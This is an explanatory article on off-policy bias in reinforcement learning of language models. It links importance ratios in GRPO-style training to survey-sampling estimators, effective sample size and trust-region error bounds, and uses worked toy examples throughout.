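# Off-policy bias from mixed, filtered and reused samples in reinforcement learning of language models

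## Where do the training responses come from?

Off-policy bias is a systematic error in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more frequent. The error arises when the update treats outputs as the system's own although another process generated or selected them. It is common in training large language models because the text passes through several pieces of software between the prompt and the update, some of it comes from an older version of the model, and some never reaches the update.

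A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far (a token is a word or a piece of one), it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software draws one token, appends it, and repeats until an end marker comes up. The result is a response y, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

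In reinforcement learning, a policy is a distribution over actions. Here the actions are tokens, and the target policy π is the model being trained.

Each response receives a reward r. In mathematics, a checker may give 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In programming, the reward may come from running tests. Where no such check exists, a second model trained on human preferences can supply the score. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe the procedure as a loop of generating responses, evaluating them, updating the model, and starting again with the updated model. When the update waits for every response to finish, generation took roughly 70% to more than 90% of the time of a training step in measurements they collected, and 49% to 58% in their own smaller runs. Most of the shortcuts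 below are meant to reduce that time.

### The policy gradient

Training aims to raise the average reward. For one prompt that average is the sum of π(y)·r(y) over every response the model could write. A change in the model's parameters changes the probabilities and leaves the rewards alone, so the gradient of the sum is the sum of r(y)·∇π(y). Nobody can list all possible responses, but the identity ∇π = π·∇log π turns the sum into an average that sampling can estimate:

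∇J = Σ π(y) · r(y) · ∇log π(y) = E[ r(y) · ∇log π(y) ], with y drawn from π

Moving the parameters along ∇log π(y) makes the response y more likely. A trainer therefore samples some responses, multiplies ∇log π(y) for each by its reward, and moves the parameters along the average.

That recipe has no explicit factor of π(y). Sampling supplies it by producing likely responses more often than unlikely ones, so the expectation must be taken over the current policy. If the responses come from another distribution, the behaviour policy μ, the same code computes Σ μ(y)·r(y)·∇log π(y), which is generally not the gradient of any objective the developers chose.

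Trainers usually subtract a baseline b from the reward, which gives the policy gradient the form E[(r − b)·∇log π], as *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) sets out for language models. The baseline may be any number that does not depend on the response just drawn, and the expected reward for the prompt is the natural choice. Subtracting it makes the gradient estimate less noisy. *ResT* (2025) proves that it also leaves the estimate's average unchanged, because the average of ∇log π under π is Σ π·∇log π = Σ ∇π = ∇ Σ π, which is zero since probabilities always sum to one. This proof only holds if the responses are drawn from π, the same policy whose gradient is taken. If they are drawn from μ instead, the sum Σ μ·∇log π is usually not zero, so the baseline also affects the average update.

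Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and the baseline is the average reward of the responses drawn. The average gradient for a response's logit (its raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities) is then its sampling probability times the difference between its reward and the baseline.

| Response | Reward | π | μ | Push, sampling from π | Push, sampling from μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
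| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.12 | +0.175 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.04 | −0.045 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.16 | −0.13 |

Response B is better than the current model's average response (0.4), so a correct update makes it more likely. But the other sampler's responses average 0.65, and an update that compares B with that average makes B less likely.

Drawing more responses from μ would reduce the variance of the gradient estimate but not its bias. If the same training step were repeated many times with fresh samples, the variance would be the spread of the resulting gradients around their average, and the bias would be the distance from that average to the true gradient. Four times as many independent responses halve the typical spread but don't change the bias. Noise also tends to cancel over thousands of steps, whereas a bias that keeps its direction adds up.

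*Off-Context GRPO* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model received extra guidance in the prompt, so that it solved hard problems more often, and was then updated as though its responses had come from the plain prompt. The gradient grew large early in training, and the reward eventually collapsed. The reward did not collapse when each response was weighted by its probability under the plain prompt divided by its probability under the guided one. Adding guidance is a much larger departure from on-policy sampling than most of those in an ordinary pipeline, so the experiment shows the mechanism but not how severe the bias usually is.

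### Groups, advantages and the ratio

A baseline has to come from somewhere. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, takes it from the model's other attempts at the same prompt. The trainer samples a group of G responses, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

A_i = r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

If two of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct response has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. When all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, which is called a zero-variance group.

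The average includes the response's own reward, which breaks the rule that the baseline must not depend on the response drawn, but this only shrinks the update by a constant factor and doesn't change its direction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that multiplying the advantage by G/(G − 1), where G is the group size, gives exactly the advantage obtained by averaging over only the other responses. Group size matters more for its effect on noise. In early experiments for *Tmax* (2026), which trained agents to work in a computer terminal, groups of 32 limited training collapse compared with groups of 8, at the same total number of responses.

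Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, this multiplies the advantages by 2 on a prompt the model solves half the time and by about 4.6 on one it solves 5% of the time. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) cites findings that the division biases the objective without improving results. This bias is present even when every response comes from the current policy, so it is separate from the sampling problem.

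The full objective, as *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives it for the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's model of that name, averages the following quantity over prompts and groups:

(1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t { min[ w_i,t · A_i , clip(w_i,t , 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i ] − β · KL }

The inner sum is over the |y_i| tokens of a response, which all share that response's advantage. The KL term, with strength β, penalizes the model for drifting from a fixed reference model. The importance ratio w is a token's probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, and is meant to correct for the difference between the two. The clip function keeps the ratio within a band around 1, which limits how far one batch can move the model. When every ratio equals 1 and the KL penalty is off, the gradient is the policy gradient given earlier, with each response's contribution averaged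 over its tokens.

In practice, the ratio's denominator does not always come from the policy that wrote the responses. Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, a document for the open-source training library verl, distinguishes three policies: the one that wrote the responses, a frozen copy of the model that the trainer evaluates before updates begin, and the model being updated. A trainer that uses the frozen copy in the denominator corrects for its own updates but not for any difference between the copy and the sampler. Li uses a second ratio to correct for that difference.

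### One batch, from prompt to update

Each batch starts with a choice of prompts. In *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out that even when the system sends out prompts in the intended proportions, subjects whose responses finish quickly can dominate the completed responses. The update then averages over a different distribution of prompts from the one the developers intended.

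Sampling settings also affect which responses are generated. Temperature divides the logits before they become probabilities, so a value below 1 favours the tokens that were already likely. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of p, and top-k keeps the k most likely. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, reports training with temperature and top-p both at 1.0, which leaves the distribution unchanged. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) used temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20. Settings like those in the second paper make μ a reshaped version of π, and the top-p and top-k cut-offs give some tokens zero probability. The target policy can be defined with or without the sampling temperature. According to *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner* (2026), verl applies this temperature to the learner's probabilities too, unless someone changes the code.

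Reinforcement learning systems usually generate responses with one program, built for speed, and train the model with another, built to compute gradients. The two programs differ in numerical precision and in their kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) defines the behaviour policy as the weights run through the inference kernel and the target policy as the same weights run through the training kernel. The same weights therefore give two slightly different policies, and the differences accumulate over a long response.

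A model's weights may change while it is generating a response. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes asynchronous training, in which sampling does not wait for the update, on nearly all of the laboratory's reinforcement learning tasks. The system can stop a response at any token, load newer weights, and continue from the same place. Different parts of a single response may therefore come from different behaviour policies. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline for a Korean model with 250 billion parameters. The pipeline records which version of the model generated each token and counts the updates since then, a number known as staleness. It leaves tokens above a set staleness out of the loss, and drops the whole response if too few tokens remain.

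Some responses never reach an update. Short responses finish first and fill the early batches, so the DeepSeek system can discard early short ones, while Solar's system builds up a stock before the first update and draws from every length band. *Neos* (2026), which trains a model to search the web and reason about images, starts up to twice as many responses as an update needs, then cancels or discards the surplus once it has enough groups with both successes and failures. Solar's pipeline also removes responses that failed because their software environment crashed. If more than half of the group remains, it duplicates remaining responses to restore the group's size. Under any of these rules, a response's chance of reaching the update depends on more than its probability under μ.

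Filtering by reward goes further, because the trainer uses the scores to select what to keep. During training of the largest model in *Jais 3* (2026), an Arabic-centred family, 80% of mathematics groups had the same reward for every response, and the system sampled 267 groups on average to obtain 128 usable ones. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) reports that, over the first 200 steps of training three small models, about 34% of the 2,048 new responses per step belonged to mixed-reward groups in the smallest model and 44% to 49% in the larger two. A group with identical rewards contributes no policy gradient, but the groups that replace it shift the batch towards prompts on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

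The trainer then makes several updates from the same batch. *QUEST* (2026), a paper on training research agents, splits a batch of 64 into four parts of 16, updates the model on each in turn, and sends new weights to the samplers only after the fourth. Even if the samplers started with current weights, the fourth part trains a model three updates ahead of the one that generated it.

Some trainers store responses and replay them in later batches. They then need to generate fewer new responses, but the replayed ones may come from policies that are many updates old. One replay method in the survey by Gholipour and colleagues accepts responses up to ten steps old.

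### Three questions for each departure

Gholipour and colleagues ask whether a process with such changes still estimates the gradient of the intended objective or optimises a different one. The answer depends on three narrower questions.

**Is the selection probability available to the trainer?** A sampler can log each token's probability when it draws the token, but nobody logs the probability that a response would finish before the system stopped waiting.

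Top-p sampling gives zero probability to the tokens it excludes. Importance weighting cannot make up for the missing responses, because it can only increase the influence of responses that were sampled.

The probability that a response is kept for training can depend on its reward. This happens when the trainer filters by score. It can also happen with a time limit that takes no account of correctness, because if wrong answers tend to run long, the limit removes failures more often than successes. The ratio in the GRPO loss does not detect this bias. It compares token probabilities, which filtering leaves unchanged, so every ratio can equal 1 in a batch that badly misrepresents what the model writes.

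## When can unequally drawn samples be reweighted?

Survey statisticians worked out how to correct for unequal selection in the 1940s and 1950s. A government that wants to know how many people work in the country's factories cannot visit them all, and a small random sample may miss the few very large factories that employ most of the workers. The government gets a better estimate by sampling large factories at a higher rate than small ones and then giving them less weight in the calculation to compensate.

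*On the Theory of Sampling from Finite Populations* (Hansen and Hurwitz, 1943) reweights unequally drawn samples when the draws are made with replacement, so a unit can be drawn more than once. Suppose each draw picks unit i with probability p_i, and unit i has value z_i, such as a factory's number of workers. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimate of the population total is the average of z_i/p_i over the draws. For each draw, the expected value of this ratio is Σ p_i·(z_i/p_i) = Σ z_i, which is the population total, so the average has the same expected value.

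*A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement from a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) covers samples in which no unit appears twice. Its estimator divides each sampled value by the inclusion probability κ_i, the chance that unit i enters the sample. Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, suggest reading the weight 1/κ_i as the number of population units that the sampled unit represents. For example, a small factory with a one-in-ten chance of being sampled represents itself and nine others like it.

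The proof that the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is unbiased takes two lines. Let I_i be 1 if unit i is in the sample and 0 if it is not, so that the average of I_i is κ_i. Summing over the whole population:

T̂ = Σ I_i · z_i/κ_i

E[T̂] = Σ κ_i · z_i/κ_i = Σ z_i

The units do not have to be drawn independently. Drawing one factory may make another more or less likely to be drawn, which changes the variance of the estimate but not its average.

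The values can also be gradients. *Stochastic Gradient Optimization with Model-Assisted Sampling* (Pohjankukka and Heikkonen, 2026) treats a training dataset as the population and each batch as a survey of it. *Survey schemes for stochastic gradient descent with applications to M-estimation* (Clémençon, Bertail and colleagues, 2015) had already proved that well-chosen unequal probabilities can make the trained parameters markedly more accurate than equal ones, provided that the trainer has some advance information about which examples matter. Unequal selection is therefore not a problem in itself, but it does harm when the update doesn't account for the unequal probabilities.

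### The importance ratio as a survey weight

For a language model, the population is every response it could write to a prompt, and the quantity of interest is Σ π(y)·f(y). Here f may be the reward, which gives the success rate, or the reward times ∇log π, which gives the policy gradient. Treat each possible response as a unit with the value π(y)·f(y), and let the behaviour policy μ make the draws. The Hansen–Hurwitz rule then divides each value by its draw probability, and the result is π·f/μ, or w·f, where w is the importance ratio:

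E[w · f] = Σ μ(y) · (π(y)/μ(y)) · f(y) = Σ π(y) · f(y), with y drawn from μ

The draw probability μ cancels just as κ did. *Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026) draws the same parallel between surveys and importance sampling. *Importance Sampling Done Right with Off-Policy Data in Fully-Utilized LLM RL Systems* (Tong, Li and Sheng, 2026) writes the ratio for a complete response as the product of its token ratios. The probabilities of the prompt and of anything the environment returns, such as a program's output, are the same under both policies and cancel. If a later step keeps each sampled response with probability κ, the correct weight becomes w/κ.

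In a toy example, the model has four possible single-token responses to a prompt, and two of them are correct. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one.

| Response | Correct? | π | μ (temperature 0.5) | w = π/μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 0.50 | 0.685 | 0.73 |
| B | yes | 0.30 | 0.247 | 1.22 |
| C | no | 0.15 | 0.062 | 2.43 |
| D | yes | 0.05 | 0.007 | 7.3 |

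The model's true success rate is 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. The cooler sampler succeeds 25% of the time because it shifts probability towards the model's most likely response, which is wrong. An unweighted average of its rewards converges to 0.25, so drawing more responses doesn't remove the bias. With the weights, B contributes 0.247 × 1.22 = 0.30 and D contributes 0.007 × 7.3 = 0.05, which add up to the true rate of 0.35.

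Without weights, drawing from the cooler sampler changes the gradient more than it changes the success rate. With the sampler's own success rate as the baseline, the average push on D's logit is 0.05 × (1 − 0.35) = 0.033 when the responses come from π, but only 0.005 when they come from the cooler sampler. The unweighted update therefore does very little to reinforce D, a correct response that the model rarely produces. The weights restore this push too, on average.

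### What the proof needs

The cancellation works only if the denominator is the probability with which the response was actually drawn. If the trainer records 0.014 for response D when the true probability is 0.007, D gets half the weight it should.

Every unit that contributes to the total must also have some chance of selection. This condition is called positivity, and Statistics Canada's *Variance estimation for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator* states that unbiased estimation of totals is impossible without it. For example, a telephone survey cannot use weights to account for households without telephones, because it never reaches any. Likewise, a sampler that never produced D would leave the weighted success rate at 0.30. Units that would add nothing to the total can have no chance of selection, so whether positivity holds depends on what the trainer is estimating as well as on the sampler.

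An inclusion probability can satisfy positivity and still be too small to be much use. For outcomes of 0 or 1, Datta and Polson give an upper bound of 1/(nδ²) on the variance of a Horvitz–Thompson estimate from n cases, where δ is the smallest allowed inclusion probability. At δ = 0.01 the bound is 10,000/n, and it grows without limit as δ approaches zero.

The remaining requirement, and the hardest to check, is that selection must not depend on the outcome in ways the recorded probabilities don't capture. Selection that depends on the outcome is called informative. The toy sampler's selection is informative because it favours a wrong answer, but its weights still work because the probability of each response is recorded. If the recorded probabilities miss some of the dependence, the weights can't fully correct for it.

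Nonresponse is the standard case in surveys. Suppose a travel survey writes to households at random, 40% of households own a car, and 80% of car owners reply but only 50% of the others do. Car owners who reply make up 32% of the households contacted and other households that reply make up 30%, so car owners send 52% of the replies. Writing to twice as many households gives 52% again. Weighting by the planned selection probabilities does not help either, because every household had the same chance of receiving a letter and so gets the same weight.

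Datta and Polson's analysis gives the size and direction of this error. As the sample grows, the unweighted average approaches

true average + cov(outcome, κ) / average κ

where cov is the covariance, which is positive when units with high outcomes are likelier to appear. In the travel survey it is 0.072 and the average reply rate is 0.62, so the estimate is too high by 0.12. The same formula applies to training responses. If correct responses are likelier than wrong ones to survive until the update, the batch overstates the model's success rate, and if they are less likely to survive, the batch understates it.

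Weights of 1/0.8 and 1/0.5 would bring the travel survey's estimate back to 40%, but the statistician doesn't know those reply rates because she can't tell which of the households that didn't reply have cars. She can measure how reply rates vary with things she knows about every household, such as region. Weighting by region removes the bias if car owners and other households within a region reply at the same rate, but she can't check this from the replies alone.

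When a filter discards responses after scoring, the trainer still has their scores and can count how many of each kind the filter removed. But a response cancelled before it finishes has no score, so the trainer doesn't know what it would have scored, just as a statistician doesn't know how someone who never returned a survey would have answered.

### Unbiased estimates can still be absurd

If all these conditions hold, the estimate is right on average over many repetitions. But a trainer gets only one batch per update, and the estimate from a single batch can be very far from that average. *The Circus Example* (Basu, 1971) illustrates this problem with an estimate of the total weight of a circus's elephants.

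A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing only one. The owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50, because Sambo was the average elephant three years ago and the trainer believes this is still so. The circus statistician objects that this isn't random sampling, so they agree to pick Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4,900. The draw picks Sambo. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the herd's total weight is then 100/99 times Sambo's weight, which is barely more than the weight of one elephant. If the draw had picked Jumbo, the big elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

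If every elephant weighed 4 tonnes, the herd would weigh 200 tonnes, but the estimate would be about 4 tonnes 99% of the time and 19,600 tonnes 1% of the time. The estimator is unbiased because these estimates average 200 tonnes, yet neither is close to the true weight. The sampling design is as much at fault as the estimator. Horvitz–Thompson works well when a unit's inclusion probability is roughly proportional to its value, because the ratios z_i/κ_i are then nearly equal. The circus elephants weigh much the same, but their inclusion probabilities differ by a factor of almost 5,000.

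Jaroslav Hájek, replying to Basu, proposed dividing by an estimate as well. For a population average, the Hájek estimator is

(Σ z_i/κ_i) / (Σ 1/κ_i), summed over the sample

When the sample is a single elephant, κ cancels and the estimated average is that elephant's weight. Multiplying by 50 gives the owner's original answer. Hájek's more general version, which Datta and Polson describe, also uses the old records. It multiplies the herd's recorded total by the ratio of the sampled elephant's present weight to its recorded weight, which gives a reasonable answer even if Jumbo is drawn.

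For responses drawn from μ, the Hájek estimator, also known as self-normalised importance sampling, is Σ w·f / Σ w. If a batch of eight responses to the toy prompt contains five As, two Bs and one D, averaging the weighted rewards gives a success rate of 1.22, which is impossible. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by eight gives 0.73, which is possible but still far from 0.35. If the batch contains six As and two Bs, averaging gives 0.30 and the Hájek estimator gives 0.36.

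The Hájek estimator has a small bias, because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages, but the bias shrinks as the sample grows. Its variance is usually lower than that of plain weighting. On the toy prompt, the variance of the success estimate, multiplied by the number of responses, is 0.61 with plain weighting and about 0.40 with the Hájek estimator in large samples. Sampling from the current policy would give 0.23.

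Datta and Polson also compared estimators by simulation, with 1,000 units whose chances of being observed ranged from 0.01 to 0.99 and were unrelated to the outcomes. Horvitz–Thompson had the largest mean squared error in every configuration. Hájek did better, and a Bayesian estimator that amounts to an almost unweighted average of the observed values did best. This is expected, because when selection is unrelated to the outcome, there is no bias to remove and the weights only add noise. When the two are correlated, the near-unweighted average has the bias given by the covariance formula, and more data won't remove it. A trainer deciding whether to weight therefore needs some idea of how strongly selection depends on reward.

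Another way to reduce the noise is to predict each unit's value and apply the weights only to the prediction errors. Pohjankukka and Heikkonen's method does this for gradients by adding up the predictions for the whole population, then adding the weighted errors of the sampled units. The result is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, and good predictions make it less variable. The method improved performance in 71% to 86% of their experiments, which were on ordinary supervised learning. Subtracting a baseline from the reward has a similar effect in reinforcement learning, since a weight of 7.3 adds less noise when it multiplies a smaller number.

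### How many samples is a weighted sample worth?

The usual measure of what the weights cost is the effective sample size associated with the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The variance of a self-normalised estimate from n weighted samples is roughly what n draws from the target would give, multiplied by one plus the variance of the weights relative to their squared mean. Dividing n by that factor gives the effective sample size, which is n if all the weights are equal and close to 1 if one weight is far larger than the rest combined. *Effective sample size* (Xi'an, 2010) discusses the approximation.

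On the toy prompt, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 1.46, so the effective sample size is 1/1.46, or 68% of the responses drawn. A thousand responses from the cooler sampler are equivalent to about 685 from the current policy. Response D makes up only 0.7% of the draws but contributes a quarter of the average squared weight. Capping its weight would raise the effective sample size but also bring back part of the bias.

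The 68% figure does not depend on which responses are correct. For this success rate, the variances above imply that the Hájek estimator gets the equivalent of 57% of the responses, because one of the two correct answers carries by far the largest weight. Plain weighting gets 37%. Tong and colleagues quote a bound for plain weighting that holds whatever the outcome. The variance is at most the largest possible squared value of f divided by the effective sample size, and it may be much lower.

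The effective sample size calculated from a single batch can be misleading. It is 3.0 in the batch of eight that contained a D. It is 7.5 in the batch of six As and two Bs, but only because that batch lacks D, the response that most needs a large weight. About 95% of groups of eight from this sampler contain no D. A low effective sample size reliably indicates a problem, but a high one may only mean that the batch is missing an important response. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. The variance is finite when there are finitely many possible responses and each has a nonzero probability of being sampled, but it can still be too large for a batch of any practical size.

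### Responses from several distributions

A training batch often mixes responses from several versions of the model, so the weight's denominator can be chosen in more than one way. The simplest choice is the probability under the policy that generated the response. A response from policy q_j then has weight π/q_j, and the average over the batch is unbiased as long as each q_j satisfies positivity.

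The alternative ignores which policy wrote the response and divides by the mixture of them all:

w(y) = π(y) / Σ_j α_j · q_j(y)

where α_j is the share of the batch that came from policy j. Veach and Guibas (1995), in *Optimally Combining Sampling Techniques for Monte Carlo Rendering*, developed this kind of weighting for computer graphics, where a program may sample the paths of light in several ways and needs to combine the results. The formula above is known as the balance heuristic. It too is unbiased, and positivity becomes easier to satisfy: a response needs a chance under only one of the sources.

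Suppose half the responses to the toy prompt come from the current policy and half from the cooler sampler. Weighting by source gives D a weight of 1 if the current policy generated it and 7.3 if the cooler sampler did. Under the mixture, D has a probability of 0.028 and therefore a weight of 1.76, whichever one generated it. The effective sample size is 81% with weighting by source and 95% with the mixture. If a share α of the batch comes from the current policy, the mixture probability is at least α·π, so no mixture weight can exceed 1/α, which is 2 in this example.

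Tong and colleagues cite a theorem by Veach and Guibas that no other non-negative combining weights can have a variance lower than the balance heuristic's by more than (1/n_min − 1/n) times the square of the true value, where n is the total number of samples and n_min is the number from the smallest source. The guarantee is therefore weak when one old policy supplied only a response or two. *Optimal multiple importance sampling* later showed that the variance can fall below this limit if some weights are negative.

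For language models, the main obstacle to weighting by the mixture is the extra computation and storage. It requires the probability of each response under every policy that contributed to the batch, so the trainer has to keep the old model weights and run each response through all of them. Weighting by source needs only the logged probabilities.

The mixture is also harder to define when the system loads new weights in the middle of a response. The denominator would then have to include the probability that each version of the model wrote each part of the text. Tong and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate this probability, because it depends on the timing of the whole system. They instead give each response its own behaviour policy, made up of the versions that wrote its tokens, and average the separately weighted results. As a compromise, they suggest grouping responses by length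 and applying mixture weights within each group. Responses of similar length usually pass through a similar sequence of versions, so the trainer could treat them as draws from roughly the same distributions.

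## Why are long responses hard to reweight?

The responses in the toy example were one token long, and the largest weight was 7.3. Models trained to reason write thousands of tokens, and the importance ratio of a complete response is the product of all its token ratios. If every token in a 1,000-token response were 1% more likely under the target policy than under the behaviour policy, the response's weight would be about 21,000. Real token ratios fall on both sides of 1, so the product grows more slowly, but it still varies more widely as responses get longer.

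Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The two policies' probabilities for a sampled token then typically differ by about 5%. Logarithms of ratios add, so after T tokens their sum has a variance of 0.0025T. The weights must average 1 under μ, which makes the average squared weight exp(0.0025T), so

effective sample fraction = 1/E[w²] = exp(−0.0025T)

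This gives an effective sample of 78% at 100 tokens, 8% at 1,000 and 0.005% at 4,000. At 4,000 tokens, the trainer would need about 22,000 responses from the behaviour policy to learn as much as from one response by the current policy. The median response at that length has a weight of 0.007, and about 6% of responses carry 94% of the total weight. To keep the effective sample at 50% for 4,000-token responses, the standard deviation would have to be below about 0.013.

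The exponential decline does not require a normal curve or independence. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on reusing old responses, relates the decline to the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions. The average squared weight under μ equals the average weight under π, which is at least the exponential of the average log-weight under π. The effective sample fraction is therefore at most exp(−KL), where KL is the divergence from π to μ. A complete response's divergence is the sum of its expected token divergences, so a constant divergence per token is enough to produce exponential decline.

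Real ratios can reduce the effective sample size sooner than the normal model predicts. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, while the sampler kept its initial weights. Under the normal model, the average log-ratio implied that the effective sample size of the token ratios would fall below one half at step 14. It fell below one half at step 11 because a few tokens had very large ratios.

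### Whole response, prefix or single token

The gradient of a response's log-probability is a sum with one term per token, so a trainer can weight each term separately. The table shows the effective sample fraction for three choices of weight in a 4,000-token response, with the same standard deviation of 0.05. In the table, w_t is the ratio of token t.

| Ratio | Weight on token t | At token 100 | At token 1,000 | At token 4,000 |
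|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | w₁ · w₂ · … · w_T | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| Prefix | w₁ · w₂ · … · w_t | 78% | 8% | 0.005% |
| Single token | w_t | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The whole-response ratio is the weight π/μ from the survey argument, and it is unbiased. In notes that follow up the blog post *When Speed Kills Stability*, Li and Liu (2025) put its variance on the order of (1 + χ²)^T for a response of T tokens, where χ² is the average squared token ratio minus 1. χ² measures how much the two policies' next-token distributions differ.

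Much of that variance is unnecessary for early tokens. Given the text up to token t, the ratios of the later tokens multiply to 1 on average, so they add noise to token t's term without correcting anything. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* that the prefix ratio, which stops at token t, also gives an unbiased gradient and has lower variance whenever the policies differ later in the response. If the policies are very close, the whole-response ratio for a response of T tokens has about T/t times the variance of the prefix ratio, or 40 times for token 100 of 4,000. If the policies are further apart, the gap in variance grows exponentially with the remaining length. The two ratios are identical at the last token.

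The proof assumes that each token has its own advantage, which depends only on the text up to that token. GRPO instead gives every token the advantage of the complete response, including the later part, which also came from the behaviour policy μ. Weighting by the prefix ratio therefore judges a token by how the response turns out when μ finishes it, and the target policy might finish it differently. Zhang and colleagues use the whole-response advantage in their experiments, so their method keeps this bias. It still had the best average score on their mathematics benchmarks for models with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters.

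GRPO uses the single-token ratio, as does PPO (proximal policy optimisation), from which it takes its clipped loss. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) splits the prefix ratio into two factors. The first is how much more likely the target policy is than μ to produce the text so far, and the second is how much more likely it is to choose the current token given that text. The single-token ratio keeps only the second factor, so it corrects for token t having been sampled from μ, but not for the earlier tokens having been sampled from μ too.

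This omission can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose a response starts with plan P or plan Q, after which the model either checks its work or doesn't. Checking raises the success rate by 0.4 after P and lowers it by 0.4 after Q, perhaps because Q leaves no room for checking. Both policies check half the time after either plan, and one shared parameter controls that probability. The behaviour policy chose P 80% of the time, but the target policy chooses it 30% of the time.

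The correct average push on the logit for checking is 0.25 × (0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.4) = −0.04. Averaging over responses from the behaviour policy instead gives 0.25 × (0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.4) = +0.06, so the update makes the model check more when it should check less. The single-token ratio for the decision to check is 1, so it doesn't correct the error. Weighting by the prefix ratios, 0.375 after P and 3.5 after Q, would restore the correct push. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) proves, with another two-token example, that the two policies' prefixes can diverge by an arbitrarily large amount even for tokens that GRPO keeps in its loss.

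Another method, GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation), takes the geometric mean of the token ratios and applies it to the whole response. Averaging the logarithms makes the ratio stable, but it is no longer the weight needed for the proof to hold. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.05, the logarithm of GSPO's ratio at 1,000 tokens has a standard deviation of only 0.0016, so almost every response gets a weight very close to 1 and is hardly reweighted.

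### How much does the missing prefix matter?

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) found an angle of 47.4° between the on-policy gradient and GRPO's off-policy gradient, although their sizes were within about 2% of each other. Comparing only their sizes would have missed the difference in direction. GRPO also clips its ratios, so the missing prefix ratio may account for only part of the angle.

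Li, Zhou and Lan found a smaller effect in a 40-step run on arithmetic puzzles with Qwen3-0.6B, again with a sampler that kept its initial parameters. The gradient computed with single-token importance weights, capped at 2, differed from the on-policy gradient no more than two independent on-policy gradients normally differ from each other. Yet the model trained with these weights ended with 20.9% accuracy on new puzzles, compared with 46.5% for on-policy training. A bias too small to detect in one batch could add up to this gap over the run, though noise from the importance weights may also have contributed.

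Single-token weights can also be noisy. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a bound on their variance that is more than twenty times the bound without weights, because a few tokens have very large ratios. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) reports that GRPO and related methods can do without the correction in common settings, and attributes their stability to clipping. This result is plausible where the policies are so close that most single-token ratios are near 1. It doesn't show that the prefix bias is small, because single-token ratios never corrected for the prefix.

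### What the error bounds guarantee

To limit off-policy error in advance, trust-region theory replaces the true objective with a surrogate that the trainer can estimate from the behaviour policy's responses. This surrogate is the average of the advantage times the sum of the single-token ratios. Its gradient is correct when the policy being trained equals the behaviour policy. As the two policies diverge, the predicted gain in reward moves away from the true gain, and the theory bounds the difference.

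Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, start from the classical bound. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the policies' next-token distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The distance between their distributions over the text before token t is then at most (t − 1)ε. Changing the choice of token t can change the expected reward by at most 2ε. Multiplying these limits, with a factor of 2 for comparing averages under two distributions, and adding over all tokens gives

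|error| ≤ 4ε² · Σ (t − 1) = 2T(T − 1)ε²

If δ is the largest KL divergence at any token, the bound for a response of T tokens is T(T − 1)δ. With δ = 0.0001 and T = 4,096, the bound is 1,677, even though the task's rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The paper tightens this bound in two ways. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between two distributions is at most the square root of half their KL divergence. Since the divergence of the prefix grows in proportion to t, the distance grows only with √t, and the bound becomes (4/3)T^1.5·δ, or 35.0. The second bound uses the divergence of the complete response, which can be much smaller than T·δ if the policies differ at only a few tokens. It grows in proportion to T and comes to 8.2 if that divergence is 0.01. If the trainer also knows the total variation distances, the tightest bound in the paper's example is 4.1.

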